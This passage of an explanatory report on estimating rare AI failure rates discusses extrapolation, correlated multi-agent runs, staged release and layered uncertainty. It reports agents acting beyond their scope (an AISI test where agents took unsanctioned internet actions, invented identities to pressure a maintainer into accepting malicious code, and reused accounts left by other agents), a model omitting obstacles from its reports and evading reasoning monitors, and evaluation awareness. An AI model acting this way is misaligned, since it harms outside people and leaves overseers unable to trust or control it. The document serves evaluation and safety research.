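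The count of participants is itself uncertain. Hall and Thompson (2026) explain in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to help analyse them. If the models that read the transcripts share blind spots, errors in the count will not cancel out. However, a moderate error would not make the binomial model fit, since even 350 participants would be far too many.

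The best response is to test the whole group of agents as one unit, at the size and with the communication channels it will have in use. This removes the need to assume that agents within a run are independent, but each trial takes as many resources as 1,200 single-agent tests. Developers can also limit how many agents can reach one another, which makes tests of small groups more relevant. OpenAI now tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The results could help estimate how easily a failure spreads, but a low rate per request is reassuring only if each agent receives few requests.

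### New versions, tools and abilities

A failure rate describes a particular system, and developers keep changing their systems. Some harms are impossible until a model gains a certain tool or ability, so their absence before then is no evidence about the version that has it.

When a harm requires many steps, small improvements in a model can cause a large jump in how often the harm occurs. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 50% of the time. It completes the whole attack about once in a million attempts. If a new version completes each step 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, more than 100,000 times as often. An evaluator who looked only at completed attacks would see none from the old version and have no trend to extrapolate. Measuring the steps separately would give some warning.

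In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited use inside the company. OpenAI explained that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, including some that tests for shorter tasks may not capture.

A later release shows that an update can also weaken existing protections. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. An evaluator who assumed that GPT-6 Astra's clean record still applied would have missed both the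 weaker jailbreak resistance and the omissions.

The system also includes the software around the model. The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* reports that a configuration error during an outside test gave one of Meta's models internet access it was not supposed to have. A model without internet access cannot attack an outside computer, however it behaves, so a failure rate measured in a sealed environment applies only while the environment stays sealed.

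Staged release is the best response to changes in the system because it exposes the actual new version to real tasks while few people depend on it. With the long-running model, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Staged release also helps with changes in inputs, but only for inputs that early users send. OpenAI notes that internal use reflects its researchers' own work and may not represent other settings.

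Monitoring after release adds to this evidence and lets developers update their forecasts, but it detects rare failures slowly. Suppose a limited release handles 100,000 tasks a day and a monitor catches half of all failures. A version that fails once in 10,000 tasks will set off about five alerts a day. One that fails once in 10 million will set off an alert every 200 days on average, and a new version may have replaced it by then.

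Some failures are also hard to see in the logs. In Sheahan's method, a reasoning model searches real conversations for misbehaviour by examining how users respond. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it may miss dangerous answers given to users who wanted them, since those users have no reason to complain. OpenAI adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done without it.

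Staged release and monitoring do not make the smoothness assumption true. A model that misbehaves only from 2032 onwards would pass every stage before 2032, and a model that can tell a limited release from a full one could behave well until the full release. An outbreak among agents may also require more agents than the early stages include.

Developers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them Apollo Research and Goodfire, whose researchers will examine the inside of its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will assess:

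- Training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not elicit such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims draw on different evidence, so a model that recognises tests would not invalidate all of them. But they can fail together if a model can hide its reasoning from monitors, because the last claim would then be false and a clean record of internal use would be weaker evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

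## How should the uncertainty be reported?

A developer that publishes a failure rate of 1% may add a 95% confidence interval, such as 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval usually covers only *sampling error*, the variation between one random set of trials and another. It leaves out uncertainty about the extrapolation model and about whether the test represents use, either of which can matter far more for rare harms. Readers may therefore be misled if they take the interval as the range in which the rate in use probably lies.

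### Three layers of uncertainty

In the earlier stress example, a straight line through a failure rate of 1% at stress 1 gave an estimate of 1 in 100,000 at stress 0.001. Suppose the 1% came from 100 failures in 10,000 trials, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.81% to 1.21%. The table shows how far each layer of uncertainty can move the estimate.

| Layer | What changes | Estimated rate at stress 0.001 |
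|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Luck in the 10,000 trials | 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Extrapolation model | A log-probit curve or a threshold replaces the straight line | 2 in 100 million, or zero |
| Match between test and use | Risky situations are ten times as common in use | 10 in 100,000 |

Running a hundred times as many trials would narrow the first range to between 0.98 and 1.02 in 100,000 but leave the other two rows unchanged. The developer could publish a much tighter interval, but the estimate might still be 400 times too high or ten times too low.

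Details of the test set-up belong to the last row. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing only the configuration of the test machines could shift agents' scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. Repeating the test on machines with the same configuration would not reveal this effect.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

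Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very low estimate also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The total probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

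Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 30,000 independent queries without a failure, extrapolates from the riskiest of them, and estimates a failure rate of one in 100 million per query. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the extrapolation is badly flawed. In that case the reader falls back on the tests alone, which by the rule of three are compatible with a rate of up to one in 10,000. The reader's overall estimate is then

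0.95 × 0.00000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001

which is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer refined its extrapolation and arrived at one in 10 billion instead, the reader's estimate would hardly move.

In the reader's view, a service that receives a billion queries a year will probably have about ten failures, but there is a 5% chance of about 100,000. Nobody should expect to observe the average, which is 5,000 failures, or 5 in a million queries. A developer can use a small release to tell these two cases apart. The first 100,000 real queries would produce about ten failures if the rate were one in 10,000, and almost certainly none if it were one in 100 million. If a reliable monitor found no failures in those queries, the developer could rule out a rate of one in 10,000, but not a rate of one in a million.

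Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a flawed model is the yield prediction for Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. An extrapolation from test queries that include no effective jailbreak would fail in much the same way. An example of a calculation error in work on language models is the wrong sign in Jones and colleagues' printed forecasting formula.

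It is hard to measure how often arguments fail, but studies of scientific papers give some indication. A statistical analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never warrant retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study they cite found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or transcription errors.

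Their main case study is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that the machine would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which physicists missed for five years while the collider ran. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion. A flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the risk is higher than stated, but nobody knew whether this one did until someone had found and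 fixed it.

### Are the added numbers only guesses?

The reader assumed two of the three inputs. Nobody measured the 5%, and the rate of one in 10,000 is only an upper bound. The next table shows how much the answer depends on those two inputs.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Rate if flawed: 1 in a million | Rate if flawed: 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times the stated figure | 100 times |
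| 5% | 6 times | 500 times |
| 20% | 21 times | 2,000 times |

The objection is right about the total, because a range from 2 to 2,000 times the stated figure is too wide for anyone to quote "5 in a million" as a measurement. But Ord and colleagues claim only that crude inputs are enough to change how people should read the original estimate. The table supports that claim, since even its most favourable entry doubles the risk.

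The calculation can also be run in reverse to find what the developer would have to defend. For the flaw to add no more than the stated risk, the guessed chance of a flaw multiplied by the guessed rate in the flawed case must be at most one in 100 million. With a 5% chance of a flaw, that rate could be at most one in 5 million, and showing this by direct testing would take 15 million clean trials. The developer could instead argue that a flaw is much less likely than 5%, but the record of these methods does not support that argument. Of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk, 28% were too high or too low by more than a factor of ten.

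*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a broader reply. It compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when doing nothing is itself one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

Extra uncertainty can raise a very small estimate much more than it can lower it. An estimate of one in 100 million can fall by at most one in 100 million, but it can rise by far more. Other critics say that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk, which would be true for an estimate near 50%. Safety arguments can still be useful even if each might be flawed, because a second argument can back up the first. If the second also has a 5% chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first one's, the chance that both are flawed is only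 0.25%, and the reader's estimate drops from 5 in a million to about one in 4 million. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, two curves fitted to the same 30,000 queries would both miss a jailbreak that none of those queries contained.

Extremely low probability estimates are the most vulnerable to flaws in the arguments behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at a conference spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Suppose the argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a trillion chance of disaster. The probability of disaster would still be 10^−24, which is 10^16 times the figure he gave. The extreme figure therefore adds no reassurance beyond what the physics provides.

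### The contents of a sound report

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions their evaluations depend on. Most of the assumptions behind an estimate of a rare harm fit on one page. The table shows such a page for the example chatbot, with invented figures for the judge and the rival curves.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and exposure | Failures per query; a billion queries a year |
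| Trials and failures | 30,000 distinct queries, one output each; no failures |
| Judge error | The judge caught 90 of 100 failures written by specialists; people read every output it flagged |
| Best estimate | 1 in 100 million, from a Gumbel line through the riskiest queries |
| Extrapolation distance | About 3,300 |
| Results under rival curves | 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 500,000 |
| Upper confidence bound without extrapolation | 1 in 9,000 |
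| Expected failures per year | 10 on the best estimate, 0.5 to 2,000 under rival curves, about 110,000 at the upper bound |
| What would change the estimate | A confirmed failure in the next 30,000 trials; new tools; signs that the model recognises the tests |

Most readers need the row for expected failures, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in 100 million and one in 9,000. A developer would plan differently for ten failures a year than for 110,000. The upper figure is a bound, not a forecast, but a developer that leaves it out hides how much of its confidence comes from the curve. The bound also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, so the page should say where the test queries came from.

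A report should also state whether its main figure is a best estimate or a protective default, like EPA's straight-line extrapolations for carcinogens. Otherwise, a reader may add a safety margin to a figure that already includes one.

The last row makes it possible to refute the estimate. If the rate really is one in 100 million, another 30,000 trials have only a 0.03% chance of producing a failure, so a single confirmed failure would nearly rule out the best estimate. For a faster check, Ord and colleagues suggest using the same analysis to predict smaller and more common accidents, then comparing the prediction with the record. The developer could forecast how often the chatbot will give partial or evasive answers to the same dangerous requests, then count them in the first week of release. A match would support the lower part of the curve but could not confirm the part beyond the data.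 An estimate should also have an expiry date. OpenAI warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate a risk while the main team tries to assess it objectively. In 2026 Anthropic tried an unusual version of this. It gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and asked it to review a section of the company's risk report. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model took 24 minutes. It found the section broadly faithful to what the company believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The model was not an independent reviewer, because the section was about whether Anthropic's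 own models are misaligned.

### Ten runs in 122

An interval can leave out a lot even when failures do occur, as a test from the summer of 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

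Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. This estimate doesn't use an extrapolation curve, which removes one source of uncertainty. But the interval assumes that the runs were independent trials of one system, and they were not. AISI attributes one of the ten runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest of the activity to Mythos 5, which gives the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
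|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The combined rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each of these models, so it doesn't describe any one of them. If all the runs had used Mythos 5, the combined rate would have been about 21%.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI says that the incidents came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. The published totals are not enough to calculate the right correction, but if the 122 runs provided only as much information as 24 independent ones, the interval for the combined rate would widen to between 1% and 27%.

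Even a corrected interval would apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The public cannot use the models in that form, which suggests a lower rate in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This probably raised the rate, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The count of incidents may still be too low, because AISI searched the transcripts with automated scans and expert reading, and either could have missed some.

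AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If they thought the people and projects were part of the exercise, the same models might behave better in a real job, or they might do the same thing in any job that looked like an exercise. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of agent tasks in the world would therefore give a meaningless total. AISI does not attempt this and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

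### What developers advise and publish

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company wants developers to prioritize three steps: defining what they intend to measure before testing, checking AI judges against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. The company also asks them to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results. Business Standard gives an example of judge error in which an AI judge passes an answer containing harmful information because the answer also includes a warning.

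This advice covers sampling error, the judge and part of the match between test and use, but none of its three steps covers extrapolation. Related guidance in Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for tests with longer conversations. If none of them produces a failure, the upper confidence bounds on the failure rate are 0.3% and 3%. Those sample sizes are reasonable for comparing models on common failures, but they provide very little information about a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

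Published results do not always include an interval. In its account of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic gives refusal rates for harmless requests of 0.075% for two models and 0% for two others, without intervals. If each model had received 4,000 such requests, 0.075% would mean three refusals. The upper confidence bound for a model with no refusals would also be 0.075%, so the test would not have shown that the models differed. Many analysts calculate an interval by adding and subtracting about two standard errors, but this shortcut makes the problem worse because it gives an interval from 0% to 0% after a test with no failures.

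When behaviour is harder to count, developers often describe its rate in words or by comparison. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as comparably low to its predecessor's. This helps readers decide whether to switch models, but does not show how often either model will fail. OpenAI came closer to a testable claim when it forecast GPT-5.5's rate of harassing replies. Changes to the simulation later prevented a fair comparison between the forecast and the outcome, but readers could at least see that the forecast was meant to be checked.

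The most serious risks get the least numerical treatment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report lists four lines of evidence for this claim, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, and names the main limitations, including evaluation awareness. This structure lets a critic challenge one claim at a time. But one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.01%. The lines of evidence may also fail together, because evaluation awareness would weaken tests of both earlier and current models.

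A revision in the same report illustrates Ord and colleagues' argument. Clubic reports that a technical setting had disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The setting also stopped the filters from logging alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access, and the gap covered nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search all of them, reviewed the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither its own staff nor deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly worrying misuse. It still raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it now thought similar unknown problems more likely. The evidence of harm had not changed, but one of the assumptions behind the old rating had turned out to be false, and the company reasonably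 became less sure of the others.

Thresholds can be as vague as ratings. In biological risk tests of Mythos 5.2, a later model, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next danger threshold, but asked how much higher the number would have to be to cross it. If a developer does not state that number before the test, readers cannot tell whether the result influenced the decision.

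### When to withhold a number

A single figure does harm when people use it to make a decision that the evidence cannot settle. Suppose the chatbot's developer has promised not to release a model that would cause more than 100 failures a year. The best estimate of ten meets that standard, but the rival curves give estimates from 0.5 to 2,000. If the developer publishes only the ten, few readers will notice that the model passed because of the curve the developer chose. The developer would do better to say that it cannot estimate the rate well enough to apply its own standard. If the limit were a million failures a year, a rough estimate would be enough, provided that the test represents actual use, because even the upper bound of 110,000 would meet the limit.

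People also tend to repeat a number without its caveats. Someone building an event tree may copy "one in 100 million" from a summary and multiply it by three other figures. Readers of the result then can't see that the number came from one curve fitted to a few queries.

Aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, a rate that no test can confirm. Aircraft engineers use that figure as a design target. They work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, add backups where the risk is too high, and check software against detailed rules for how people write and review it. Inspectors can then examine each part of the argument that the design meets the target. A developer that extrapolates a rate of one failure in a billion queries cannot offer such an argument, because engineers cannot yet verify the design of a learned model in this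 way. The aviation example therefore does not show that reporting very low rates without direct evidence is harmless.

A developer that declines to estimate a rate but releases the model anyway has in effect treated the rate as acceptable. It should therefore publish the number of trials and failures, the direct upper bound, its reason for not going beyond that bound, and the rate that would have changed its decision. AISI comes close to this in its account of its incident. It reports the counts and test conditions without generalising from them, so outsiders can calculate the interval and see why it should not be applied elsewhere.
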